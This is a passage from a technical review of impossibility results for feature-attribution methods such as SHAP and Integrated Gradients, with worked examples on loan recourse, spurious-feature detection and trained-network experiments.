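A feature with a score of 0 may therefore raise the output, lower it or have no effect, and the same is true of a feature with a score of 2. A user who took the score of 2 to mean that a small increase in the feature would raise the output would be right about only one of the last three models.

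None of these models is exotic. To reach the neighbourhood from −2, the rising model climbs with a slope of 4.75 and the falling model with a slope of 5.25. For inputs between 0 and 1, the two functions are

rising: −2 + 4.75z − 3.75 × max(0, z − 0.4),

falling: −2 + 5.25z − 6.25 × max(0, z − 0.4),

so two ReLU neurons are enough for either of them. If the model has further features, one can add the same function of those features to both versions. The scores of the other features then match as well.

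### The proof

By Theorem 3.4, such pairs always exist. For any two behaviours g₀ and g₁ in the neighbourhood, the class contains two models, one with each behaviour, that have identical scores. One can also choose the shared score of feature j in advance, and this slightly stronger result is no harder to prove.

Extend g₀ and g₁ beyond the neighbourhood by keeping each constant at the value it has at the nearer edge, and call the extended functions G₀ and G₁. Then define

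r(z) = max(0, |z − xⱼ| − δ).

This function is 0 throughout the neighbourhood and increases steadily outside it. Because the baseline has some weight outside the neighbourhood, the average m = E[r(Bⱼ)] is greater than 0, and it is finite if the feature has a bounded range. Now consider

fⱼ(z) = G₀(z) + t × r(z)

for any number t. Changing t leaves the behaviour in the neighbourhood exactly as it was, but it changes the score:

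aⱼ(f) = g₀(xⱼ) − E[G₀(Bⱼ)] − t × m.

As t runs through all the numbers, so does the score. For any target score s, one can therefore solve for t:

t = (g₀(xⱼ) − E[G₀(Bⱼ)] − s) / m.

The same calculation with G₁ gives a model with the other behaviour and the same score s. Both models use the same functions for all the other features, so the scores for those features agree too. This proves Theorem 3.4. In the worked example, with a target score of 2, t is −4.75 for the rising model and −5.25 for the falling one.

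Theorem 3.3 follows in three lines. Take a model f₀ in F₀ and a model f₁ in F₁ that have the same scores a. Any test h returns the same probability h(a) for both, so

specificity ≤ 1 − h(a),

sensitivity ≤ h(a),

and the sum is at most one.

Because the proof lets us choose the shared score freely, it also limits how well users can do by relying on that score. If a test uses only the score of feature j, its specificity is at most one minus the highest probability it ever returns, and its sensitivity is at most the lowest. The more the verdict depends on the score, the smaller the sum becomes. If a user answers "falls" with probability 0.7 when the score is negative and 0.3 when it is positive, both guarantees are at most 0.3 and the sum is at most 0.6. The natural rule, "rises" for a positive score and "falls" for a negative one, has a sum of zero. This means that the class contains a rising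 model and a falling model for which the rule is certain to give the wrong verdict, though it need not be wrong about every model.

### What happens when a premise fails

The theorem applies to a user who sees a single attribution at a single example. Knowing the outputs at the example and the baseline would not help, because the paired models in the table agree on both. But a second attribution at a nearby example can help. With the baseline still at 0 and f(0) = −2, both models have a score of 2 at z = 0.5, but at z = 0.6 the rising model has 2.1 and the falling model has 1.9, so the change in score shows whether the model is rising or falling.

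SHAP is linear only in its marginal form. The conditional form draws the values of the missing features only from baseline inputs that match the features already in place. Suppose features 1 and 2 always have the same value in the baseline distribution, and the model depends only on feature 1. Once feature 2 has its value from the example, feature 1 must have the same value, so conditional SHAP divides the credit equally:

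a₁(f) = a₂(f) = (f₁(x₁) − E[f₁(B₁)]) / 2.

Feature 2 receives a score although the model ignores it, so the method is not linear and the theorem does not apply. The user is still no better off, because a rising model and a falling model have identical scores if they have the same output at the example and the same average on the baseline. If the features are independent in the baseline, the two forms of SHAP give the same scores and the theorem applies to both.

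Restricting the function class can help a great deal. In a linear model, the score of feature j is its weight multiplied by xⱼ − E[Bⱼ], so the score reveals the weight whenever the example differs from the baseline average. But a small step beyond linear models is enough to lose this. With the example at 0.5 and the baseline at 0, consider the parabolas

6z − 4z² and 12z − 16z².

Both parabolas are 0 at the baseline and 2 at the example, so both have an attribution score of 2. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the first rises with a slope between 1.2 and 2.8, while the second falls with a slope between −0.8 and −7.2. The class of parabolas does not satisfy the richness assumption, because a parabola cannot continue in straight pieces. The assumption is therefore sufficient for the failure but not necessary.

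If the steepness of the model has a known limit, some scores rule out some models. For example, if no slope can exceed 5, the output can rise by at most 2 between the baseline and the edge of the neighbourhood at 0.4. A model that fell from 0.4 to 0.5 would then have a score below 2, so a score of 2 rules out all such models. A score of 0 rules out neither rising nor falling models, because the connecting slopes in the table are only −0.25 and 0.25.

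A rich model class can make incomplete methods uninformative too. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) considers a user who knows a model's output and gradient at one input. If the class contains all polynomials, this information doesn't help the user predict the model's decisions at other inputs, because for any finite set of those inputs and any labels for them, some polynomial fits all the labels and still has the given output and gradient. The same explanation becomes informative if the models' gradients are bounded and cannot change too quickly.

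The assumption about the baseline excludes a case in which scores are informative about local behaviour. If the baseline is 0.45 and the example is 0.5, the score is f(0.5) − f(0.45), the effect of a change within the neighbourhood. It is 0.05 for the rising model and −0.05 for the falling one. Scores can also be informative for a feature with only two possible values. The only possible change is from one value to the other, and in an additive model the score is the exact effect of that change if the baseline has the opposite value from the example.

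In principle, any amount of weight outside the neighbourhood is enough for the theorem, but a very small amount requires extreme models. Suppose the baseline is 0.45 with a probability of 99 per cent and 0 with a probability of 1 per cent. The score is now

f(0.5) − 0.99 × f(0.45) − 0.01 × f(0).

For both models to score 0, the rising model must output 4.95 at z = 0 and the falling model −4.95, although neither output exceeds 0.1 in size within the neighbourhood. A user who knew that every output lies between −1 and 1 could rule out this pair. Under that restriction, any two models with slopes of 1 and −1 in the neighbourhood, even ones with different outputs at the example, could share a score only if the baseline were 0 with a probability of at least about 2.6 per cent. A baseline close to the example can thus make the scores informative in practice even when the assumption technically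 holds. The usual baselines, such as a black image or the whole training set, are rarely that close.

### Other impossibility results for attributions

Several other theorems establish limits on attributions, and they differ in what they hold fixed. Bilodeau and colleagues compare two models at the same example, while Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, compare examples within one model. They prove that no attribution method for piecewise linear models has both of these properties in general: the scores depend only on the weights and the constant of the linear piece that contains the example, and the output can be recovered from the scores and the example. The second property is a looser version of completeness.

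Their example is a model of two features that computes x₁ + 3x₂ if both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ if both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives these scores:

| Example | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

All three examples lie on the same piece, where the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. Yet x₂ appears more important at the first example and x₁ at the last, because the path from the baseline also crosses the other piece, and the share of the path that lies there differs between examples.

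The general result follows from counting. A linear function of D features has D weights and a constant, which is one number too many to encode in D scores. This argument requires the scores to vary continuously with the weights, since otherwise a single score could store two numbers by interleaving their digits. Srinivas and Fleuret's theorem does not depend on linearity in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense, so it covers methods that theirs leaves out. It shows that two desirable properties conflict, but doesn't establish that a user will fail to answer any particular question.

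Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, trace the difficulty to the range of inputs that an explanation summarises. They show that eight popular methods, including Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and a common version of SHAP, all fit a linear model to the network and differ only in the inputs they fit it to and how they measure the error. The plain gradient uses inputs extremely close to the example. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero uses the whole line from zero to the example. This helps explain the pair of models with a score of 2. Both models rise by 2 over a distance of 0.5, so each fitted line has a slope of 4, but the models' own slopes at the example are 1 and −1.

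Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its greatest error is at least as large as that of the best linear fit to the entire model. For the function z² on inputs from 0 to 1, the best line is z − 1/8, which is off by up to 0.125. The tangent at 0.1 stays within 0.01 of the curve for inputs up to 0.2 but is off by 0.81 at z = 1. This theorem applies to explanations that are neither complete nor linear in the sense of Theorem 3.3. But it guarantees only that the explanation fails somewhere, and the user may not care about that region, whereas Theorem 3.3 is about failure right next to the example.

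Even a method designed around the user's question can face conflicting requirements. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, study attributions meant to offer recourse, a change to the input that would get the user a better decision. They require the scores to point towards a change that the user can make and that achieves the user's goal. They also require the scores to be robust, meaning that they change continuously with the input, so that similar people receive similar advice. For any goal that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, apart from trivial cases, they construct a continuous model for which no attribution method can meet both requirements.

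The function f(x) = x² shows the conflict between continuity and recourse. Suppose the user can move by at most 1 and wants to raise the output by at least 0.5. Above x = 0.25, only a move to the right achieves this, so the score must be positive. Below −0.25, only a move to the left does, so the score must be negative. A continuous score must therefore be zero somewhere in between, where it gives the user no advice even though a move in either direction could succeed. This impossibility holds even for methods with complete knowledge of the model, which Theorem 3.3 doesn't address. However, Fokkema and colleagues show that a method can always offer recourse if its scores may jump, while no test based on complete and linear scores can beat guessing in the worst case, even if the scores may jump.

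Retraining the same kind of model can also change its attributions. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) examine rankings of features by overall importance, such as their average absolute SHAP value. They consider whether a ranking can agree with the scores of each trained model, stay the same for every model, and order every pair of features. If two features are strongly correlated, one trained model may rely more on the first and another more on the second. A fixed ranking of the pair must then contradict one of the two models. The result's practical importance depends on how often retraining reverses the order. Caraker and colleagues found such instability in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

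In Caraker and colleagues' theorem, "complete" means that the ranking has no ties, not that the scores sum to a difference in outputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both linear and complete in the second sense, so the paper's introduction is wrong to say that Bilodeau and colleagues proved these properties cannot coexist. Their Theorem 3.3 is about what users of such methods can't infer. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging importance over many retrained models and accepting ties between correlated features. This stabilises the ranking, but does not tell a user how any one of those models would respond to a small change in an example.

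## Attributions used to choose changes and to detect irrelevant features

People usually consult attribution scores to make a decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change, and a radiologist wants to know whether a chest X-ray classifier reacts to the hospital's watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues formalise both questions as hypothesis tests about a model's behaviour near one example, so their theorem about complete and linear methods applies to both. They also argue that the plain gradient can succeed where SHAP and Integrated Gradients fail, and compare the methods on trained networks.

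### Two tasks as hypothesis tests

Both tasks concern one feature j of an example x. The other features keep their values, and feature j may take any value between xⱼ − δ and xⱼ + δ.

- Algorithmic recourse: under the null hypothesis, the output rises as feature j rises. Under the alternative, it falls.
- Spurious-feature detection: under the null hypothesis, the output is the same for every value of feature j in this range. Under the alternative, it changes by at least some chosen amount ε.

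A spurious feature is one that a model uses even though it is irrelevant to the right answer. The second test checks only whether the model uses the feature, so the radiologist still has to judge whether a watermark has anything to do with pneumonia.

The recourse task is much easier than the applicant's real problem because it requires only the direction of a change, not how large the change must be or whether the applicant could make it. It also excludes models whose output rises and then falls within the range, since these satisfy neither hypothesis.

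### What positive scores and zero scores leave open

Corollary 3.9 applies Theorem 3.3, the general result on complete and linear methods, to these two tasks. For recourse, take one behaviour that rises near the example and one that falls:

g₀(z) = z − xⱼ and g₁(z) = −(z − xⱼ).

For spurious features, take one that is flat and one that moves by ε in each direction:

g₀(z) = 0 and g₁(z) = ε(z − xⱼ)/δ.

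Under that theorem's assumptions, the function class contains two models that behave in these ways but have identical scores, so specificity and sensitivity sum to at most one for either task. The proof allows the shared score to take any value, including the values that users are most likely to misread.

Suppose a lender's model outputs a probability of approval, and one of its features is credit utilisation, the share of available credit that the applicant is using. The applicant's utilisation is 30 per cent, the baseline is 0 per cent, and δ is 10 percentage points. The table shows two models that differ only in how they treat utilisation.

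| Utilisation | 0% | 20% | 24% | 30% | 36% | 40% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

If the lender approves anyone with an output of at least 0.58, the applicant should raise utilisation to 36 per cent under model A and lower it to 24 per cent under model B. The attribution score is 0.20 under both models. Model B is plausible, since a lender might prefer some use of credit to none but distrust heavy use. A positive score therefore means only that the applicant's current value leads to a higher output than the baseline value does, not that increasing the feature would raise the output.

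A zero score also doesn't imply that the model is insensitive to the feature, as the watermark example shows. Let the watermark's brightness be 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, let the baseline be a black image, and let δ be 0.1. One model outputs 0.5 at every brightness. Another outputs 0.5 at a brightness of 0, 0.4 at 0.8, 0.5 at 0.9 and 0.6 at 1, with straight lines in between. The watermark scores zero in both models, though the second model's output changes by 0.2 across the neighbourhood from 0.8 to 1.

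Two models can also be identical near the example but have very different scores, as Bilodeau and colleagues point out in a poster on the work. If model A's output at the baseline were 0.75 instead of 0.35, the score would be −0.20, but the right advice to the applicant would be the same.

Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of an attribution even when the model stays the same. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) illustrates this with the model x₁ − x₂² and a person whose features are (16, 4). The features are independent, so the Shapley value of x₂ is the baseline average of x₂² minus 16. This value is −3 if x₂ is uniform between 2 and 5 in the baseline, where the average is 13, and +12 if x₂ is uniform between 2 and 8, where the average is 28. The slope at x₂ = 4 is −8 in both cases, so a small increase in x₂ lowers the model's output for this person.

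Applied papers sometimes describe attribution scores in ways that encourage the inference that the impossibility results rule out. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals*, which uses Shapley values to explain predicted risks, says that a feature with a positive attribution "generally increases the output of the model". This is reasonable as a comparison with the baseline, but the score does not support a clinician's conclusion that raising a patient's reading would raise the predicted risk.

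### When the gradient gives the right direction

The gradient isn't complete, so the corollary does not cover it. Propositions 3.5 and 3.6 support using the gradient, because it describes the model's behaviour correctly if the changes are small enough, though how small depends on the model. In Bilodeau and colleagues' January 2024 revision for PNAS, the proof starts with a model and then chooses a radius to suit it. A user has to work the other way round, because they know what change they are considering but not which model they have.

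No single radius works for every differentiable model. For any δ, write u = z − xⱼ and compare

f(z) = u and f(z) = u − 2u³/δ².

Both functions have a slope of 1 at the example, but a step of δ to the right raises the output of the first by δ and lowers that of the second by δ. With δ = 0.1, the second function is u − 200u³, where u is the distance to the right of the example. It peaks at about u = 0.04 and drops below its starting value at about u = 0.07, so an applicant who followed its gradient and took a step of 0.1 would end up worse off.

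The following version of the claim does hold. If a model is differentiable at x and its slope d in feature j is not zero, then there is a radius, which depends on the model, within which every step in the direction of d's sign raises the output and every step the other way lowers it. The user can calculate a safe radius if they know a limit M on how fast the slope changes. A step of length h in the right direction changes the output by at least

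|d|h − Mh²/2,

which is positive for every h below 2|d|/M. With M = 10, a slope of 0.5 is reliable for steps of up to 0.1, and a slope of 0.05 only for steps of up to 0.01.

The formal recourse task is easier than this because it covers only models that rise or fall throughout the neighbourhood. A differentiable function that rises throughout cannot have a negative slope anywhere, so a non-zero gradient always has the right sign, whatever the radius. The gradient can fail to show the direction only when it is zero. For instance, u³ and −u³ both have zero slope at the example, where u = 0, but the first rises and the second falls.

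Zero gradients are the main difficulty in detecting spurious features. The function εu²/δ² has a slope of zero at the example but changes by ε at the edge of the neighbourhood. A constant function has the same gradient at the example, so for any fixed radius, a gradient-based test for spurious features can guarantee no more than guessing can on the class of all differentiable models. In a ReLU network, the gradient is exact inside the linear piece that contains the example, so a zero gradient does mean that the model is insensitive to the feature there. But the piece may be very narrow, and the gradient does not indicate its width.

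### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the failures occur in practice, using real datasets that included CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and tabular data on wine quality. They repeatedly trained a network to high accuracy and calculated attributions for various features each time. They then perturbed the features and used the networks' responses as the ground truth for both tasks.

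The comparison covered SHAP, Integrated Gradients with two baselines, and three methods that rely on the network's behaviour near the example. These three were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the example, and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on randomly altered copies.

The user turns a score into a verdict by choosing a threshold. In the recourse task, for instance, they might answer "rises" whenever the score is above it. Bilodeau and colleagues plotted how often such tests gave the right verdict when the null hypothesis was true and when the alternative was true. The ROC curve shows the trade-off between these two rates as the threshold varies. Ignoring the scores gives a result on the diagonal, where the rates sum to one, while a useful method's curve lies well above it.

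SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. The local methods did better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to chance on images.

Accuracy alone would not have shown this. If the output rises with the feature in 80 per cent of cases, someone who always answers "rises" is right 80 per cent of the time without looking at a score, but misses every case where the output falls. According to the poster, the tests' accuracy was sometimes above 50 per cent for this reason, yet the tests still did not beat guessing.

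The poster also says the curves are what Bilodeau and colleagues expected from the theory, which is not quite right. The theorem limits the worst case over a function class, whereas the curves show average success on trained networks. A method could have a worst-case sum of one and still do very well on average. The poor averages are therefore a separate finding, and probably the more worrying one for a practitioner.

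The precision of such averages depends on the number of answers. With 200 answers for one feature, half for rising cases and half for falling, each rate would have a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, and their sum up to 7. The true uncertainty would probably be larger, since answers from the same network or about the same example are not independent. In a sample this size, a modest advantage for SHAP on a particular feature could easily go undetected, though a strong one could not.

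### What the experiments count as a correct answer

The results on images depend heavily on the choice of single pixels as features. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and a single pixel rarely matters much to the classification. The ground truth may therefore depend on tiny differences in output, which would help explain why even the gradient did no better than chance.

Testing each pixel separately also doesn't answer the radiologist's question. Suppose a watermark consists of two pixels, both with a brightness of 1, and the model outputs the brightness of the brighter one. Darkening either pixel alone has no effect, because the other still has a brightness of 1, so by the single-pixel standard the model is insensitive to both. But removing the whole watermark lowers the output from 1 to 0. With a black baseline, SHAP gives each pixel a score of 0.5. The experiment would count both scores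 as errors, even though they add up to exactly the effect of removing the watermark.

The size of the change matters in the same way. A model might output 0.7 whenever the watermark's brightness is above 0.5, and 0.4 when there is no watermark. Slightly brightening or dimming a watermark of brightness 0.9 doesn't change the output, so the local test classifies the feature as unused. SHAP with a black baseline gives it a score of 0.3, which is the effect of removing the watermark and arguably what the radiologist wanted to know. An applicant may also be considering a large change, such as paying off a loan.

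Widening the neighbourhood does not make SHAP reliable in general, because SHAP usually uses the training data as its baseline, so its score averages over many replacement values. Two models can have the same average but respond differently to the particular value the user has in mind. In the experiments on these small networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients poorly predicted the effect of slightly changing one feature. The experiments did not test how well the methods predict the effect of removing a feature.

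A test on larger models would need features that are meaningful on their own. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) designs such a test using features from a sparse autoencoder. The test changes a feature's strength and compares the effect with the feature's SHAP score, measuring size and direction separately. It also passes unedited activations through the autoencoder, so that errors the autoencoder introduces are not counted as effects of the change. Testing only the features with the highest SHAP scores would narrow the range of scores and make the method look worse than it is, so the design also includes random selections and the full set of 116 features. The edits are scaled to the features' typical activations, and may therefore be much larger than the small changes in the theorem.

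### Explanations given to loan applicants

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) uses credit data to test whether people could get approved by changing a feature that an explanation highlights as one of the most important by SHAP or LIME score. For a model built from decision trees, it finds that both methods fail to pick out the features that people could change to get approved.

Even a well-chosen feature may be of little use without the direction and size of the change needed. Monthly income appeared in 48.1 per cent of the SHAP explanations, with no indication of whether it should go up or down. Credit utilisation appeared in 32.3 per cent, but 9 per cent of individuals would be approved only if they changed it by specific amounts. This failure is partly due to the format, which lists features without the signs that SHAP supplies. Restoring the signs would not reliably fix the problem,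 as models A and B show, and a sign cannot specify an amount.

Attributions can work better if they start from a change already known to succeed. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) takes a counterfactual, an altered input that gets the desired output, and uses Shapley values tied to it to identify which alterations are necessary. Across four datasets, twelve models and five ways of finding counterfactuals, this method achieved the same effect with 26 to 45 per cent of the original edits.

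The credit example shows why this helps. If the baseline is a utilisation of 24 per cent instead of 0, the score is 0.55 − 0.52 = 0.03 under model A and 0.55 − 0.58 = −0.03 under model B. The score then measures the change the applicant is considering, so it distinguishes the two models. The baseline also lies inside the neighbourhood, where the theorem does not apply. But someone must first find a change that works, and the attribution only removes the unnecessary parts of it.

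### Different meanings of "irrelevant"

Other researchers have also found that attributions mislead about irrelevant features, but they don't all mean the same thing by "irrelevant". *Explainable AI needs formalization* focuses on suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target but still help a model predict it. Suppose a model calculates the weight of some apples by subtracting the weight of their basket from the combined weight. The basket's weight alone is no help in predicting the apples' weight, yet SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and the gradient all generally give such a variable a non-zero score. In Bilodeau and colleagues' task, a non-zero score would be correct, because the model's output does depend on the basket's weight. It would mislead only someone who took it as evidence of an association in the data.

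The same distinction limits what we can learn from Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog. It fitted four kinds of model to simulated data, ranked the features with four explanation methods, and compared these rankings with the coefficients that had generated the data, repeating this 500 times. When a ranking disagrees with the coefficients, the comparison cannot show whether the explanation is wrong about the model or the model learned a different relationship from the one that generated the data.

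A logical definition leads to a sharper conflict with SHAP. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs models in which one feature's value is enough to fix the prediction regardless of the other feature, yet that feature's SHAP score is zero. Some of these models have real-valued features and outputs. A smaller invented case shows how this can happen. Two features are each 0 or 1, all four combinations are equally common in the baseline, and the example being explained is (1, 1).

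| Input (x₁, x₂) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When x₁ is 1, the output is 1. Setting x₁ to 1 lowers the average output from 1.5 to 1 if x₂ is unknown, and raises it from 0.5 to 1 if x₂ is known to be 1. The two effects cancel, as they did in the invented cancer trial, so the SHAP score of x₁ is zero. The score of x₂ is −0.5, although changing x₂ at this input doesn't change the output. Because the features interact, both readings of the scores fail here even without the assumptions about continuous features in Corollary 3.9.

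*The Explanation Game* (2025) defends Shapley values against such examples. It traces the problem to v(S), the average output when only the features in S are known, rather than to the formula that divides up the total. It claims that replacing v with a logic-based function overcomes all the limitations reported in this line of research. Those limitations concern which features matter to a prediction, so even if the claim is correct, a measure of relevance does not show an applicant which way to change a feature.

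### Defences of SHAP and local replacements for it

The most principled defence of SHAP is that it is meant for a different question from the one in the theorem. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace common failures, including sensitivity to the baseline and disagreement between methods, to the assumptions built into each method. They argue that attributions have meaning only relative to those assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The checklist would have prevented some misreadings, since a reader who knows that the baseline is 0 per cent is less likely to treat the score as advice about 36 per cent. But even if the lender reported every detail of the method, the applicant still could not tell model A from model B.

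*Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* makes a more practical case, reporting that SHAP, feature rankings and plots of average effects usually gave a coherent picture of the same model. It concedes that this evidence is anecdotal, and agreement between methods is weak support if they share a blind spot. Its better argument is that the SHAP values of many predictions can be combined into an effect plot. In an additive model, the SHAP value of feature j at each value z is fⱼ(z) minus a constant, so the plot shows the shape of fⱼ, including where it rises and falls. The corollary does not rule this out, because it concerns a single attribution at a single example.

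Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) accept the criticism and change the method. In *VARSHAP*, they replace SHAP's baseline with random perturbations centred on the example, and measure how much the output's variance falls when a feature keeps its actual value. They report that this method outperforms SHAP and LIME on synthetic and real data, and that its scores remain stable when data far from the example changes.

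The change helps to detect irrelevant features but not to choose how to alter a feature. In an additive model, the score of feature j is minus the variance of fⱼ under the perturbations. The perturbations are normally distributed and can take any value, so if fⱼ is continuous and its score is zero, fⱼ must be constant and the model is insensitive to feature j. But even in a linear model, an applicant cannot tell from the score whether to raise or lower a feature. The score is −wⱼ² times the variance of the perturbation, where wⱼ is the feature's weight, so with a variance of 0.01, weights of 2 and −2 both give −0.04.

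The gradient keeps the sign of an effect, and its advantage for small changes also holds outside neural networks. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) studies graphs of arguments that support or attack one another, and how each argument affects the difference in strength between two others. It proves that gradient-based scores always have the same sign as the effect of a sufficiently small change in an argument's initial strength. Scores based on Shapley values or on removing the argument can have the opposite sign. In the paper's counterexample, the score is positive, but even arbitrarily small increases in initial strength shrink the difference.

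## What worst-case theorems say about networks trained on real data

The main objection to both sets of theorems is that they concern the worst function in a class, whereas users want to understand networks trained on real data. A proof that misleading functions exist does not show how often training produces one, on how many inputs the user's predictions then fail, or whether the user can tell. These questions are independent, so a method might mislead users about only one unit in a thousand but do so on every photograph.

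### How often training produces a misleading function

Geirhos and colleagues raise this objection and offer two replies. First, their counterexamples are very simple functions rather than convoluted ones that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training procedure, would never learn. Second, these functions belong to a rich family of similar ones, so the argument does not depend on one unusual case. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly point out that uncountably many pairs of models have the same attribution scores but behave differently near the example.

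Neither reply shows how often training produces the counterexamples. An uncountable set can still be improbable. Uncountably many numbers lie between 0 and 0.001, but a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has only a one in a thousand chance of being among them. And a function's simplicity suggests that training could find it, but doesn't show that it often does. Geirhos and colleagues concede that their counterexamples may be more or less likely depending on the training data. They think a full answer would require understanding in detail which models SGD learns from realistic data, which would also settle some very large open problems in learning theory. Bilodeau and colleagues also allow that structure from the data or the learning algorithm might make attributions more useful in practice, though SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in most of their experiments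 on eight datasets.

Theorem 1, the main result on visualisations, applies to perfectly trained networks, but its proof uses different training data for the early ramp and the late ramp. If the distribution of inputs and labels were fixed, every perfectly trained network would output the average label at each input the distribution covers, so these networks could produce at most one of the two ramps. The theorem therefore does not show that a fixed collection of photographs leaves the network's output undetermined.

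Hidden units are a different matter, because the data determine only what the network outputs, not how it calculates this. Suppose the average label at x is x itself, for inputs between 0 and 1. A perfectly trained network then outputs x. It could do so by averaging two hidden units:

early: 1.98x − 1.96 × max(0, x − 0.5),

late: 0.02x + 1.96 × max(0, x − 0.5).

Both units have their only minimum, 0, at x = 0 and their only maximum, 1, at x = 1, so they have the same visualisation. At x = 0.5, however, the early unit's activation is 0.99 and the late unit's is 0.01. The counterexample can therefore still occur in hidden units, the ones researchers most want to visualise, even when the dataset is fixed. It is unknown how often SGD would produce a network that computes the output this way rather than with one hidden unit that equals x.

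### On how many inputs a prediction fails

Theorem 1 guarantees a large error on at least one input. To find out how large the error is on average, one can calculate the average gap between the two ramps over all inputs from 0 to 1. The gap is zero outside the two extremes and forms a triangle between them, with a height equal to the range of activations, so

average gap = (f_max − f_min) × |x_max − x_min| / 2.

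If the activations run from 0 at x = 0.2 to 1 at x = 0.8, the average gap is 0.3. The argument that bounds the largest error also applies to averages, so any decoder has an average error of at least half the average gap, here 0.15, on one of the two ramps. A decoder that predicts a straight line between the extremes and flat stretches outside them has an average error of exactly 0.15 on both. Always guessing the midpoint gives an average error of 0.425. For a user who knows that the unit is one of these two ramps, the visualisation therefore reduces the average error by almost two thirds, but it does not reduce the guaranteed largest error.

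Other pairs of units differ almost everywhere. For example, the low unit could have an activation of 0.01 everywhere except for a narrow dip to 0 at x = 0.2 and a narrow spike to 1 at x = 0.8. The high unit could have an activation of 0.99 everywhere except for a dip to 0 and a spike to 1 at the same places. If each dip and spike is 0.02 wide, the two units differ by 0.98 on 96 per cent of inputs.

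| Pair with the same visualisation | Largest gap | Average gap | Average error that no decoder can avoid on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramps, extremes at 0.2 and 0.8 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Ramps, extremes at 0.45 and 0.55 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Low and high units | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.48 |

For images, the spikes do not have to be steep. Suppose the low unit departs from 0.01 only on images that are within 0.25 of one of the two visualised extremes in every colour value. The extremes must differ by at least 0.5 in some colour value, so that these regions do not overlap. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, the images this close to a given extreme make up at most 0.5^150,528 of all possible images, a fraction with more than 45,000 zeros after the decimal point. The activation changes by less than 4 times the largest change in any colour value, so a user who knew only that the unit was 4-Lipschitz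 could not exclude this case. A photograph that differs from each extreme by more than 0.25 in at least one colour value has an activation of 0.01 in the low unit and 0.99 in the high one.

Geirhos and colleagues remark that they could have proved the same results for average errors, up to constants that depend on the number of dimensions, because L_p norms are equivalent on bounded, finite-dimensional spaces. This equivalence holds for lists of finitely many numbers, such as a single image, but not for units, which are functions with infinitely many possible inputs. For example, a triangular spike with a height of 1 and a width of 0.001 has an average of 0.0005 over an interval of length 1, and narrower spikes of the same height make the average as small as desired.

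The mistake matters for some function classes but not for others. Suppose a unit has one input, its activation never decreases as the input increases, and its activation is 0 at x = 0.45 and 1 at x = 0.55. It must then be 0 at every input below 0.45 and 1 at every input above 0.55. A user who predicts these values, and 0.5 in between, has an average error of at most 0.05, so no average-error version of Theorem 1 with a fixed constant can hold for monotone units. For neural networks in general, the claim still holds because of the low and high units, which consist of straight pieces that a ReLU network can compute exactly. This argument uses a new construction rather than the equivalence of norms, and neither unit resembles one that we would expect training to produce.

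### A sign that is wrong for more than a quarter of models

Bilodeau and colleagues offer one result that averages over models instead of considering the worst one. Proposition 3.10 concerns models with a single feature,

f(x) = ax^n − x,

where n is a fixed whole number of at least 2 and a is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The example is x = 1, and the average of X^n over the baseline lies between 1/2 and 1. The proposition states that for any complete and linear method, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope at the example with a probability between 0.25 and 0.5.

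If n = 2 and the baseline X is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, X averages 0 and X² averages 0.64. The slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1, and the score is a × (1 − 0.64) − 1 = 0.36a − 1.

| a | Slope at x = 1 | Score | Do the signs agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.892 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | −0.64 | No |
| 2 | 3 | −0.28 | No |
| 3 | 5 | 0.08 | Yes |

When a = 1, the output at the example is 0. The outputs at the two baseline values are −0.16 and 1.44, which average 0.64. The score is therefore −0.64, even though a small increase in x raises the output.

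The slope is positive if a exceeds 0.5, but the score is positive only if a exceeds about 2.78. Their signs disagree when a lies between these values, which has a probability of about 31 per cent. In general, the proof shows that they disagree at least whenever a lies between 0.5 and 2, which has a probability of 28.6 per cent.

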